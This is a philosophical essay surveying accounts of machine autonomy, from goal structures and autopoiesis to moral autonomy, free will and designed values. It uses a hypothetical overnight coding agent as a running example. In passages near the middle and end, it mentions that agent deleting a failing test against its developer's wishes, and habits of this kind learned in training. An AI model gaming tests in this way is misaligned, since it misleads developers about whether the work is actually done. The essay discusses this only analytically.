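Applying Rohde and Stewart's approach to machines requires some idea of which mechanisms to look for. Covrigaru and Lindsay argued in 1991 that a machine can be autonomous without any freedom from cause and effect. They observed that most people find a dog more autonomous than a chess computer, although the computer is far better at a difficult task. On the standard scientific view, both are physical systems that follow laws, so Covrigaru and Lindsay looked for the difference in the two systems' goals rather than in their predictability.

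They define a goal as a pair

*G* = {*s*, *F*},

where *s* is the system's current state and *F* is a set of final states that does not include *s*. A child whose mother asks him to wash the dishes has an achievable goal, which ends when the sink is empty. A maid who has to make sure that there are always clean dishes in the cupboard has a homeostatic goal, which comes back whenever the supply runs low. Some homeostatic goals do not fit the definition, as Covrigaru and Lindsay admit, because the system is already in one of the final states and has to stay there.

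They conclude that an autonomous system has several top-level goals, meaning goals that are not just steps towards another goal, and can choose between them. Some of these goals must be homeostatic. The chess computer is not autonomous because it has "a one-track mind" and can only play chess. It does not matter where the goals came from. A person who chooses between television and the cinema chooses autonomously even if she already had both goals. The operating system UNIX gets a new goal whenever a user starts a program, but hardly anyone would call it autonomous for that reason. The account does not require the system to be unpredictable, so a deterministic machine could qualify.

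This standard directly challenges Popa's argument, which relied heavily on the fact that designers supply a machine's goals. It is also stricter than engineering autonomy. The overnight coding agent has one top-level goal, which ends when the tests pass, and when it chooses between repairs it is choosing between sub-goals. By this standard, it is closer to the chess computer than to the dog. An agent that maintained a program for months, and decided each morning whether to fix bugs, improve security or speed up the code, would come closer to meeting the standard.

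Goals are only some of the evidence for calling a machine autonomous. Covrigaru and Lindsay list ten features that make people more likely to call a system autonomous, including selective attention, the ability to cope with a changing environment, and not needing further programming once it is running. A machine can have each of these to a greater or lesser degree.

They then say that autonomy is "a property of a description of a system" and not an objective property of the system. This is close to Tollon's suggestion, but their list does not support the claim very well. Which goals count as top-level may depend on how we choose to describe a machine, but we can find out whether it needs further programming, and we can get that wrong.

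### Relative to a frame or up to the observer

Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, give the most systematic case for bringing in the observer's choices. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that nobody can measure it without first choosing a reference frame. The frame consists of four choices:

- A boundary between the system and its surroundings. Someone holding a stick could count as a system with or without the stick.
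- A set of causal variables, used to decide whether the system is the source of its own actions. In some cases, one reasonable set reveals an agent and another reveals none.
- A principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, so that the rock's goal of rolling downhill can be excluded.
- A decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

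These choices resemble the choice of a level of abstraction, but they cover the system's boundary and a standard for its goals as well as which features to record. Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave to later work a formal definition of frames and a proof that agency depends on them.

The first two choices matter most for autonomy. In an example that Cummins takes from the literature, a mother cat moves a kitten closer to keep it warm. The source of the movement is the mother, not the kitten, but if we draw the boundary around the whole family, the movement comes from inside. Both descriptions are true, and they don't conflict because they are about different systems.

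Abel and colleagues call the choices "arbitrary", which may suggest that a machine is autonomous whenever an observer wants it to be. Motion is a useful comparison here. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train moves at 30. Her speed relative to the ground is

30 + 1 = 31 metres per second,

and relative to the train it is 1. She has no speed until somebody specifies a frame, and anyone may choose either. But nobody can choose the answer. A person who says that she is walking at 5 metres per second relative to the train is wrong, and people on the platform can work that out as well as the other passengers can.

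Autonomy can be relative in this way without being up to the observer. A coding agent may have worked all night independently of its developer but not of a second program that blocks risky commands. We choose which of the two to ask about, but the answer depends on what happened. If the developer approved six commands from her phone at midnight, the claim that the agent worked without her is false, even if she has forgotten the approvals and everyone on the team believes the claim.

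The comparison between agency and speed is weaker in two respects. Physicists have equations that convert a speed in one frame into a speed in another, but no such equations exist for agency. Also, choosing a principle for meaningful goals seems more like deciding what the word "goal" means than like choosing a frame. Two people who disagree about whether a thermostat's goal is meaningful may still agree about everything the thermostat does. Their dispute would be about a definition, which passengers on a train don't need to settle before measuring how fast someone is walking.

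Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, aim to separate a system's own organisation from an observer's interpretation of it. They base agency on internal coarse-graining, in which the system groups its detailed states into broader ones as part of a self-referential loop. If this works, at least one way of describing such a system would come from the system itself. A thermostat's division of temperatures into too hot and too cold would not obviously qualify, because someone else sets the threshold.

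Everyone else has to decide how to choose a frame. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's stance could supply a principle, which is to prefer the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. This would be sensible for studying behaviour, but it could give the wrong result for autonomy. The best way to predict the Turk's moves is to treat the cabinet and the man inside it as one system. That system did play chess without outside help, but the people who paid to see it wanted to know whether the machine could play by itself.

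## Whether a designed thing can make its own laws

People who watched the Turk had to decide whether the man in the cabinet counted as part of the machine. A living cell seems to require no such decision, because it builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Some biologists and philosophers conclude that autonomy is a real property of systems that produce and maintain themselves. This is a stronger claim than Rohde and Stewart's, because their fortified ascription is still an observer's judgement. These biologists and philosophers also argue that ordinary design cannot give a machine this property.

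### How a cell produces itself

Maturana and Varela, the biologists who told the story of the submarine, called self-production "autopoiesis". Their *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) defines an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces components, which in turn keep regenerating the network and make it a distinct unit in space. They use "machine" for living things too. In a cell, enzymes turn nutrients into new parts, including more enzymes and the molecules of the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to go on reacting. The cell replaces parts as they wear out, so its material changes while its organisation as a network stays the same. A thermostat also keeps something constant, but that is the temperature of a room, not its own organisation.

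A car also contains linked processes. Fuel burns, pistons move and wheels turn, but these processes don't make the pistons or wheels, which came from a factory. Maturana and Varela call a machine allopoietic if it produces something other than itself, and they deny that such machines are autonomous. They add that an observer sets an allopoietic machine's boundaries by deciding what counts as its inputs and outputs. The coding agent fits this description. We can count its log file as part of the agent or as something it produces, and nothing in its operation determines which is correct.

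Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) described a minimal self-producing system in *Autopoiesis* and simulated it on a computer. They judged ordinary machines "by constitution non-autonomous" because a machine exists as a unit whether or not it is operating, as a car does when it sits unused in a garage.

This complaint differs from Tollon's, which was that people take part in making a machine. Maturana and Varela see no reason why people could not make a living system, and they call it "nonsense" to fear that designing one would destroy our awe of life. A cell assembled in a laboratory would be as autonomous as any other if it went on producing itself. We could even find this kind of autonomy in a designer's view of a system if that view included which processes produce which parts, although Tollon said the word "autonomy" could not refer to anything there.

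### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

In his 1979 book *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, Varela extended the idea beyond chemistry. His closure thesis is that "every autonomous system is organizationally closed". A system is closed in this sense if its processes depend on one another for their existence and together form a recognisable unit. It can still take in material from outside, as a cell takes in food. Its processes do not have to build physical parts, so self-producing systems are only one kind of autonomous system.

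Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal*, contrast constitutive autonomy, the subject of this tradition, with behavioural autonomy, which concerns only a system's conduct. They argue that behavioural autonomy is too easy to achieve. Some writers have extended it to a remotely controlled Mars explorer, and one credited both humans and thermostats with an overriding concern about "what to do next". Constitutive autonomy, they say, is more exactly defined but applies mainly to actual organisms. It excludes every robot of the time and most or all artificial agents, including those that researchers build to study autonomy.

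Engineers can fairly easily fix the definition of behavioural autonomy by requiring that nobody steer the machine while it works, which excludes the Mars explorer. The definition of constitutive autonomy may not need fixing, since a definition can be right even if few things meet it; "mammal", for example, excludes nearly all animals. Froese and colleagues recommend treating the two as separate dimensions, so that a robot can have a high degree of behavioural autonomy and no constitutive autonomy. They judged that robots' behaviour had become more autonomous since the early 1990s, but that there had been little research on how a machine's identity could arise from its own operation.

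Researchers disagree over whether constitutive autonomy comes in degrees. Varela held that a system either produces itself or does not. Mark Bickhard, whom Froese and colleagues cite, counts any active contribution a system makes to its own persistence as autonomy, and such contributions can be large or small. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock before its battery runs out would have a little autonomy on Bickhard's account and none on Varela's.

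### Closure, self-distinction and precariousness

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, give a definition that we can apply to particular cases. For them, an autonomous system consists of several processes that actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. It has three properties:

- Operational closure: every process in the system depends on at least one other process in the system, though it may depend on outside conditions too.
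- Self-distinction: this network of dependence determines what belongs to the system, and the system's own activity upholds it.
- Precariousness: without the network, but under otherwise equal physical conditions, each process would tend to run down.

The phrase "otherwise equal" matters. A frozen embryo can last for years without working, but only because somebody has changed its temperature.

Their simplest example is an autocatalytic cycle, a set of chemical reactions that sustain one another. Substance A might speed up the formation of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The table compares this cycle with a cell and the overnight coding agent.

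| Condition | Autocatalytic cycle | Cell | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational closure | Yes: each reaction depends on another in the cycle | Yes: enzymes and membrane maintain one another | Only within a run, where each command depends on earlier results |
| Self-distinction | Only formally: a reaction either belongs to the cycle or does not | Yes: the cell builds a physical boundary | No: makers and users decide what belongs to the agent |
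| Precariousness | Yes, if the substances break down or drift away | Yes: its parts decay unless the cell replaces them | Only for the run, since the parameters stay on disk |

Di Paolo and Iizuka accept that the cycle is operationally closed. But they think a self-built body supports talk of behaviour and agency in a way a cycle does not, and they concede that their definition may need refining to reflect this difference.

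The coding agent comes closer to the definition while it is running, because its activity stops if someone cuts the loop that feeds results back into the model. But the loop does not sustain itself. Other software and an outside power supply keep it running until the tests pass.

The definition may also be too broad. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, so the burning and the melting each stop if the other does. Cummins was willing to call flames autonomous, but *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) disagrees. It argues that a flame can recover from a small puff of air, but only reacts and cannot select between actions. A cell, by contrast, does work to move ions across its membrane, which keeps water pressure from destroying it. The paper therefore requires an autonomous system to have processes that control its exchanges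 with its environment, as well as processes that build it. Some such requirement seems necessary if autonomy means governing oneself and not merely lasting.

### Why full design would rule out autonomy

Di Paolo and Iizuka use this account of autonomy to argue against ordinary design:

1. To make its own laws, a system must be able to build itself at some level.
2. A system does not build itself if a designer has fully specified its identity and it cannot regenerate its own constitution.
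3. So such a system can follow only the laws contained in its design, however adaptable or lifelike its behaviour is.

Di Paolo and Iizuka compare a designed system to a train on a track that somebody else has laid. A designer can let the system learn, but its learning will eventually meet a limit that the designer imposed. For example, MENACE learns to play noughts and crosses by gaining and losing beads, but no number of games could change how many beads it gains for a win. They argue that a system can avoid this only if its limits result partly from its own activity.

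Di Paolo and Iizuka separate physical limits from functional ones, anticipating the objection that organisms also obey laws they did not make. A cell cannot change the laws of chemistry, but it makes the membrane that determines which molecules can enter and react.

The word "partly" is a bigger problem. A coding agent that writes itself a file of lessons, and later avoids whatever the file warns against, has limits that result partly from its own activity. Di Paolo and Iizuka could exclude it because it does not regenerate its own constitution. But their argument would then depend entirely on step 1, which they support mainly by pointing to living things. They "boldly state" that organisms are autonomous and that only a self-generated identity could make them so. This is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks a machine could make rules for itself without making its own parts.

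Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only full design. Di Paolo and Iizuka suggest that engineers could instead design the conditions (the right materials and organisation) in which an autonomous system would form itself. Moreno and colleagues also think that strict design and autonomy are incompatible, so they look for systems that are "artificial and not fully designed". Their examples include protocells, simple cell-like systems that researchers are trying to assemble from basic molecules. People would help make a protocell much as a gardener helps grow a tomato. Constitutive autonomy is therefore compatible with design as making, but not with design that specifies everything about the finished system.

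Training a neural network already resembles this approach, because nobody writes the weights. But a network does not have to maintain itself during or after training, so leaving details to an automatic process is not enough.

Leaving details unspecified can also take more skill than specifying them. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey in evolutionary robotics, in which a computer varies the controllers of robots over many generations and keeps those that score best. The experimenters wanted a robot to learn whether a light marked the position of a goal it could not see from a distance. In half the cases the light stood next to the goal, and in the other half far away. When the score depended only on finding the goal, the robots evolved to ignore the light and follow a fixed rule such as "always go left", which worked 50% of the time. Averaged over all the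 cases, the light carried no information, so it was useful only to a robot that first found out which arrangement it was in.

The researchers then gave robots in the early generations extra points for approaching the light. After they withdrew this bonus, robots evolved that could learn the arrangement. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that more sophisticated behaviour may need more intervention by designers, even though the system is supposed to build itself.

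### Two simulated robots that choose their targets

Di Paolo and Iizuka present two models of machines that seem to set their own goals. One of them, the self-instructing agent, moves left and right beneath falling shapes. Its neural network evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds when an external signal was 0, and to do the reverse when the signal was 1. The best versions succeeded more than 85% of the time. A circuit of two artificial neurons then replaced the external signal. The circuit oscillates until a shape comes into view, then settles at a high or low value depending on where it was in its cycle. With this circuit, the agent sometimes approaches a circle and sometimes avoids it, so an observer might call it capricious.

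They give this as an example of how not to model autonomy. They point out that the circuit could sit in another room and steer the agent by remote control, so a component has simply replaced a human operator.

The circuit and the rest of the agent do nothing to sustain each other, which is a better objection than where the circuit is located. Location alone can't be the problem, because a person would be no less autonomous if surgeons replaced some of her nerves with radio links. The same lack of mutual support would count against a coding agent with an extra program that picked the agent's goal each morning, although Covrigaru and Lindsay might call that agent autonomous because it chose between several goals.

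The other robot has wheels and sensors for two kinds of light, A and B. Each of its artificial neurons has two bands of firing rates, one associated with each light. A connection into a neuron changes by

Δ*w* = *η* × *z* × *p*,

where *η* is a constant set by evolution, *z* is the firing rate of the neuron that sends the signal, and *p* depends on the firing rate of the neuron that receives it. Inside either band *p* = 0, so the connection stays as it is. Outside the bands, the connections change in a way that tends to bring the neuron back into one of them. Evolution favoured robots that could approach either light while keeping their neurons in the matching bands. Di Paolo and Iizuka call this homeostatic, because the network acts to keep its own activity within limits.

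When both lights were present, the robot always went to one of them. In a series of 100 presentations with the lights in random positions, it approached B for the first 25 and A for about the next 35, and then switched again. The researchers also recorded its state at four points in the series and tested each state with many other arrangements of the lights. In the states from presentations 20 and 50, the robot went to its preferred light in almost every arrangement, even if that light was out of view. In the states from 25 and 95, its choice depended on where the lights were.

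In another test, Di Paolo and Iizuka swapped the lights while the robot was heading for A. If the robot was far away, it turned and followed A to the new position. If it was close to the spot where B now stood, it went to B. Its preference therefore depended on both its internal state and its surroundings, and no component controlled the rest. They conclude that autonomy is a property of how a whole system is organised, not a function the system performs.

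Neither robot is autonomous by their definition, and they call both models of autonomy, not instances. A model can help explain something without being an example of it, just as a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel need not carry passengers. The designers fixed the bands in the homeostatic robot, and artificial selection made the lights matter to it. Its body and wiring would stay intact whatever it did, whereas an animal that stops looking for food will die.

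The homeostatic robot shows that stable but changeable preferences can arise without a goal-setting component. The robot developed them without producing any part of itself, so it is not evidence that they require self-production.

### Control by the environment and control by a plan

Both robots respond to their surroundings, which some people would take as a sign that they lack autonomy. *Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden, 1993) describes two opposing intuitions about this. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that the environment controls what people do, and most people feel that this would leave them little autonomy. But some roboticists build insect-like machines that react directly to their surroundings and call these autonomous, while regarding a robot that carries out a stored plan as a puppet.

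Boden uses three scales, which Wheeler later borrowed, to reconcile the intuitions. Responding to the environment reduces autonomy most when the response depends only on the present situation, and less when past experience has shaped the response. Following an inner plan reduces autonomy most when someone else imposed the plan, and less when the system produced it and can revise it. A driver who brakes for a child is responding to her environment, but she does so using skills she acquired and because of concerns she can reflect on.

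On this account, a designed thing can have some autonomy. Boden describes simulated insects whose "brains" evolve to suit a task. If the task does not require whiskers, the connections to the whiskers may disappear and the eyes may take over the neurons. Nobody planned this result, although people set up the evolution.

Di Paolo and Iizuka agree that neither the environment nor one inner part should simply drive the system. But they warn against measuring autonomy by how much of a system's behaviour has internal causes, because all behaviour has both internal and external causes. Moreno and colleagues add that it is hard to say what counts as a higher degree of self-modification, since many single-celled organisms repair and reshape themselves more than complex animals do. This is a good reason not to combine Boden's scales into a single score, but she doesn't need one to show that the two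 intuitions are compatible.

### Machines that nobody could instruct

Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, wanted engineers to distinguish self-regulating machines from self-law-making ones. A self-regulating machine, such as a ship's automatic pilot, corrects its departures from a path someone has given it, whereas a self-law-making machine would develop the laws by which it regulates itself. Smithers thought that biology, philosophy, ethics and law all share this stronger idea of autonomy, and that robotics had lost it through loose use of the word.

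He also argued that robots would need to make their own laws to cope with the places where people live and work. The layout of a town changes slowly, but its details change all the time, so a robot there would often meet situations it had never experienced. The coding agent gives some reason to doubt this, because it shows that a machine can apparently develop new strategies without developing its own standards. It handles unforeseen errors with strategies it acquired in training, while people still decide what counts as success.

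If Smithers were right, engineers would have to choose between making a robot autonomous and being able to instruct it. Riegler's *The paradox of autonomy* distinguishes subgoal autonomy, in which a machine finds its own way to a goal that people set, from emerging autonomy, in which the machine's goals are its own. Engineers judge a robotic lawnmower by its output, cut grass, whereas animals act to control their input, as when they drink to stop feeling thirsty. An instruction to a system that controls its input can trigger a change in it but cannot determine what the change will be. Riegler's paradox is that engineers give robots increasing autonomy so that they can work among people, but a truly autonomous robot would have goals independent of ours and we could no longer instruct it. Gransche's car that refuses to drive to Munich would be an example.

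Riegler considers whether people could domesticate such machines, as they did horses. He is not very hopeful, because people have succeeded with only 14 of 148 mammals. Among other conditions, the animal has to breed in captivity, have a pleasant disposition and not panic easily. Mammals at least share much of our genetic make-up, whereas an artificial creature might meet none of these conditions.

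Instructing a constitutively autonomous machine still seems possible. A horse remains constitutively autonomous while it carries a rider, and a person can follow an instruction because she agrees with it. Bakers get yeast to raise bread by controlling its warmth and food, although yeast can't follow instructions. Instructions fail when a system's goals conflict with them, and this can happen without constitutive autonomy. The coding agent that deleted a failing test acted against what its developer wanted, although it produces no part of itself.

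### Whether this is only a definition of life

A sceptic may suspect that the argument against machine autonomy is true by definition. Maturana and Varela hold that a physical system is alive if and only if it is autopoietic. If autonomy is the same as autopoiesis, then "no robot is autonomous" means only that no robot is alive, which engineers never denied. Moreno and colleagues encourage this suspicion by calling autonomy the main feature of life and suggesting that we might call an artificial autonomous system "alive".

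Defenders of the view can reply that self-production is only one form of autonomy. Froese and colleagues find it unsatisfactory to restrict autonomy to living systems, because people also want to call some artificial and social systems autonomous. Di Paolo and Iizuka define autonomy so that it does not require metabolism. A pattern of activity in a nervous system, for instance, might sustain itself by causing the behaviour it needs to continue. Habits may work this way. Someone who takes the same walk every day strengthens the habit, which would fade if she stopped. A robot with a factory-built body could perhaps have such habits too, although Di Paolo and Iizuka leave open whether this kind of autonomy can exist without a body that builds itself.

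This reply keeps the view from being trivial, but it makes the view depend on an observer again. A cell's membrane seemed to set a boundary without anyone having to choose one. If the processes need not build anything physical, someone has to choose which processes to consider, and Di Paolo and Iizuka themselves require closure only "at some level of description". Even so, the observer does not decide whether those processes meet the requirement, because whether a habit would fade without practice is a question of fact.

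Suppose that a group of AI agents earned money by repairing software, used it to buy electricity and replacement computers, and trained their own successors, and that each of these activities would soon cease without the others. The group might then meet all three of Di Paolo and Iizuka's conditions, even if people had built all the original agents. Someone who examined only one agent's weights would find no sign of this.

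## Moral autonomy, free will and having been designed

A group of AI agents that paid for its own electricity might still be unable to ask whether repairing software was worth doing. Moral autonomy requires that ability, because it depends on having reasons of one's own. A machine can have engineering autonomy no matter who built it, but its makers may matter more for moral autonomy, because if they chose everything the machine cares about, its reasons may be theirs rather than its own.

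### Johnson's five conditions

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. They belong to the moral world because the way people design them makes a moral difference, but they do not act in the sense that morality requires. She takes five conditions for moral action from the philosophical literature:

1. The agent has beliefs, desires and other mental states, including an intention to act.
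2. It does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. Its internal state causes this behaviour and directs it rationally at some state of the world.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

A computer can meet the last four conditions. For example, when a program sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, its internal states cause an outward event that harms a patient. But Johnson denies that computers have mental states, and adds that even if they did, they would lack an intention to act, because that intention has to arise from the agent's freedom.

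Johnson explains this with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs about a woman called Mary and the same desire to stop her from doing something terrible. Each sees a gun within reach. John shoots Mary and Jack does not. Their beliefs and desires cannot explain the difference, so Johnson attributes it to an intention that John freely formed. She admits that this makes human behaviour "somewhat mysterious", but thinks morality would make no sense without this freedom.

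Some researchers reply that certain machines are non-deterministic too, such as neural networks, which learn to behave in ways their programmers cannot follow. One could answer that unpredictable behaviour may still have causes that fully determine it. Johnson instead says we have "no way of knowing" whether a machine's indeterminacy resembles ours in the way that matters. This is weaker than her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because it implies that we also can't know that the two differ.

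Her other main argument is that a computer's purposes come from the people who design and use it. Designers set up a system to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, which Johnson calls the system's intentionality, and users put it to work by supplying the inputs. Suppose soldiers bury a landmine and a child steps on it years later. Nobody intended to kill this child, but the intentions of the designer and the soldiers explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson therefore thinks it is a mistake to call the mine's behaviour autonomous. She takes the same view of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and gets better at it with practice, because people programmed how it learns.

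The landmine example shows that people share in what a machine does, but the machine could still be an agent. The soldiers also acted on someone's orders and with someone else's weapon, and they were agents. The difference between the soldiers and the mine has to be that the soldiers formed their own intentions, so the landmine argument depends on the one about freedom.

Tollon reports a related argument from Johnson and Miller about machines that take over human jobs. They hold that a traffic light and an officer directing traffic perform the same task but are not morally the same. An officer who waves a lorry into a cyclist out of spite does something wicked, whereas a light that sticks on green is only faulty. They also contrast scientific models, which have to match the world, with operational models, which only have to get results. A share-trading program, for example, has to make money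 but need not think like a broker. Calling it a moral agent because it does a broker's job would reduce morality to function.

They are right that doing the same job is not enough for moral agency. But a traffic light also has no beliefs, plans or concept of a cyclist, so the comparison doesn't show which of these missing things matters. Someone who thought that a machine with all of them would be a moral agent could accept everything they say about the traffic light.

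### Whether moral autonomy needs libertarian free will

Tollon objects that Johnson's idea of freedom brings in "unnecessary metaphysical baggage", namely the dispute about determinism. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Incompatibilists hold that nobody could act freely if determinism were true, while compatibilists hold that people still could. Libertarians (in this debate, not in politics) are incompatibilists who think that determinism is false and that people do act freely.

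According to Tollon, Johnson presupposes libertarianism, which is far from generally accepted, so we would have to settle the free will debate before we could use her account of autonomy. Johnson does say that accountability is coherent only because human behaviour is not determined, and a compatibilist would deny that. But a controversial premise may still be true, and the story of John and Jack raises a worse problem. If nothing in the two men's beliefs, desires or characters accounts for John's intention, it is hard to see why forming it was something John did and not just bad luck.

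Many compatibilists say that a person acts freely when she acts on her own reasons, without coercion, and would have acted differently if she had seen good reason to. On this view the two men differed in some way, perhaps because Jack was more afraid of prison, and both could still have acted freely. An intention to act would then be a state that settles what the agent will do and responds to the agent's reasons. Nothing in this description excludes computers. The overnight coding agent settles on a repair and drops it when the tests fail, although it may not have reasons of its own.

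Johnson's "never" therefore fails on a compatibilist account, but a narrower conclusion might hold. She could argue that present computers lack mental states, though she would need an argument that does not appeal to freedom. Or she could argue that a computer's intentions belong to the people who made it. Compatibilists can take this second argument seriously, because many of them agree that someone under hypnosis may not be acting freely even though she is doing what she wants. If giving a machine its values is like hypnotising a person, the machine lacks moral autonomy whether or not determinism is true.

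### Where one's values came from

The philosopher Alfred Mele defended a view of this kind in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. He imagines Ann, a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of reflection, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values and erase her competing ones. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the two women are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, the difference must lie in how they acquired their values.

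Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), apply this to machines. They want to avoid a familiar stalemate in which philosophers name a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion or self-reflection, and roboticists promise to build it. So they assume a robot has every capacity that moral agency requires, and argue that it may still not be autonomous because people engineered those capacities. They also consider treating robots like companies and other groups, which act only through members who keep control of their own actions. But a robot eventually works without continuous human control, so they have to look for the problem in its history.

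They rely on Mele's notion of compulsion. An attitude is practically unsheddable if the agent's psychology prevents her from voluntarily creating conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Only an unsheddable attitude can be compelled, and a compelled attitude is authentic only if the agent arranged the compulsion herself, as a smoker might by paying a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust her.

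A new robot differs from Beth in having no earlier values for anyone to erase. Mele covers this with a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable attitudes already in place. The devil overrides nothing, because the agent had no control over its mental life beforehand, but the attitudes are still compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots are in the same position:

1. An agent does not authentically hold an attitude that something other than itself has compelled it to have.
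2. A robot needs some initial attitude, such as a reward function to maximise, or it would have no motive to do or learn anything.
3. Its designers give it this attitude, and it cannot shed it.
4. So the attitude is compelled, and the robot is not autonomous in what it does because of it.

The robot may learn a great deal later, even things that surprise its designers, but the initial attitude will have guided the learning.

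### A nurse and a machine with the same values

Suppose a nurse called Nora and a machine work on the same hospital ward. Both would break a rule rather than leave a patient in pain. Both have thought about this priority and approve of it. Nora's parents taught it to her from infancy, and engineers gave it to the machine.

Nora also started with attitudes she did not choose. A baby who wanted neither food nor comfort would have had no more motive to learn than a robot without a reward function. The claimed difference between Nora and the machine must therefore be that designers gave the machine an attitude it can't shed.

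Suppose Nora and the machine each wonder whether they care about pain too much. If both could give up this priority by reflecting on it, neither is compelled to hold it, and it doesn't matter that engineers gave it to the machine. Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot could not give up its initial attitudes, but designers could presumably build one that can revise them.

If neither could give it up, we have to ask whether Nora's upbringing compelled her. Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate this reply. They accept that genes, upbringing and surroundings may determine a person's character, but answer that the kind of determination is what matters. However, they do not identify what makes engineering the wrong kind, and the obvious candidates also apply to Nora. Her parents intended her to have this priority and gave it to her before she could judge it.

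Hakli and Mäkelä follow Mele in saying that compulsion does not need an agent behind it, so natural selection could be a source of compulsion too. It presumably gave Nora her dislike of pain and her tendency to love her children, and she probably can't shed either. If these traits don't undermine her autonomy, then starting with traits it can't shed is not enough to undermine the machine's.

A better distinction is that parents have to work through a child's growing judgement, whereas engineers can set a reward function without the machine taking any part. Nora could ask why suffering came first, notice when her parents ignored their own advice, and argue with them at fifteen. This difference is real, but it is one of method. It would count against a person whose parents had indoctrinated her, and in favour of a machine that had acquired its values through years of argument with people.

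Modern training also complicates the claim that designers put the attitude there. In reinforcement learning, the reward is usually a score that a separate program calculates during training, and the finished model need not contain it. A coding agent that learns to delete failing tests has acquired a habit that nobody wanted. Makers can therefore compel a machine to have attitudes they never designed. Such a habit doesn't make the agent autonomous, since the agent may be unable to shed it.

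### Whether a machine could change its final goal

Hakli and Mäkelä give an example of someone who does shed the values he grew up with. A tyrannical soldier raises his son to think as he does, and the son becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, the son begins to question what he is doing, goes through a crisis, and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine this happening to a robot.

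Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that a machine could be fully autonomous, that is, able to decide for itself what its goal or principle of action will be. He does not claim that anyone could build one now. His opponents, who include Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of advanced AI, think that a rational agent would never change its final goal. It judges every action by that goal, and adopting a different one would make it less likely to achieve the one it has. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paper clips goes on until it has turned the whole universe into them.

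Totschnig replies that an agent's goal is not separate from its understanding of the world. The machine has to decide what a paper clip is. Once it has used up all the paper and all the people who might use paper clips, it is unclear whether another piece of bent wire would still count as a paper clip. A technical definition would not permanently solve the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. If someone had left us a goal about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things released, we would have to abandon the goal or guess what its author would have wanted after learning more chemistry.

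He considers a further argument incontrovertible. An AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals it considered valid.

This argument skips a step, because an agent can understand that a goal has no justification without being moved to drop it. An anthropologist may know what makes an act shameful in some society and feel no shame about doing it. The machine would give up making paper clips for lack of a justification only if it already cared about justification, and someone would have had to give it that concern. But the mercenary, too, could turn against killing only because some attitude he already had, perhaps pity, made killing hard to bear. People always revise some of their values by relying on other values they have not yet revised. If this was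 enough to make the mercenary's new values his own, it could be enough for a machine.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis 2020), a commentary on Totschnig, gives a more practical reason to expect machines to change their goals. The argument that they never would depends on their predicting the results of their actions perfectly. No machine can do this, since a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. Machines have to use shortcuts, such as choosing the first action that seems good enough, so they might change their goals by accident or even on purpose. An accidental change would not make a machine autonomous, because the machine would not have chosen it.

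Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires an agent to be able to change its final goal. A machine whose goal was to serve humanity might make paper clips until there were enough and then find something more useful to do. Many people would call it fully autonomous even though its final goal stayed the same. This seems reasonable, since we would not think Nora less autonomous if she could never bring herself to stop caring about suffering. On Mele's account, though, we would still need to know how the machine got its goal.

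### Rules that come from outside the machine

*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (Hew, 2015) turns the concern about origins into a formal test. Let *S* be a machine, *S*′ whatever supplied the rules that *S* follows, *S*″ whatever supplied the rules of *S*′, and so on. A machine may have several such chains, because its rules can come from several sources. If every chain reaches an outside human after a finite number of steps, *S* is not a moral agent. A mousetrap's rules trace back to humans in one step, since people designed and set it.

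Machines that learn also fail this test, because they change the rules they act on but the program that makes the changes stays as a human wrote it. Hew extends the argument by Grodzinsky and colleagues about machines that rewrite their own tables, pointing out that the part of the table that does the rewriting remains intact. Having machines build other machines for many generations would not help either, since a mousetrap at the end of such a line would deserve no more praise than any other mousetrap. AI systems that write most of the code for their successors therefore make the chain longer, but it still leads back to people.

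A machine could avoid failing only if its chain of rules formed a loop, so that it rewrote the rules it uses to rewrite its rules. Hew thinks this is beyond foreseeable technology, but does not call it impossible.

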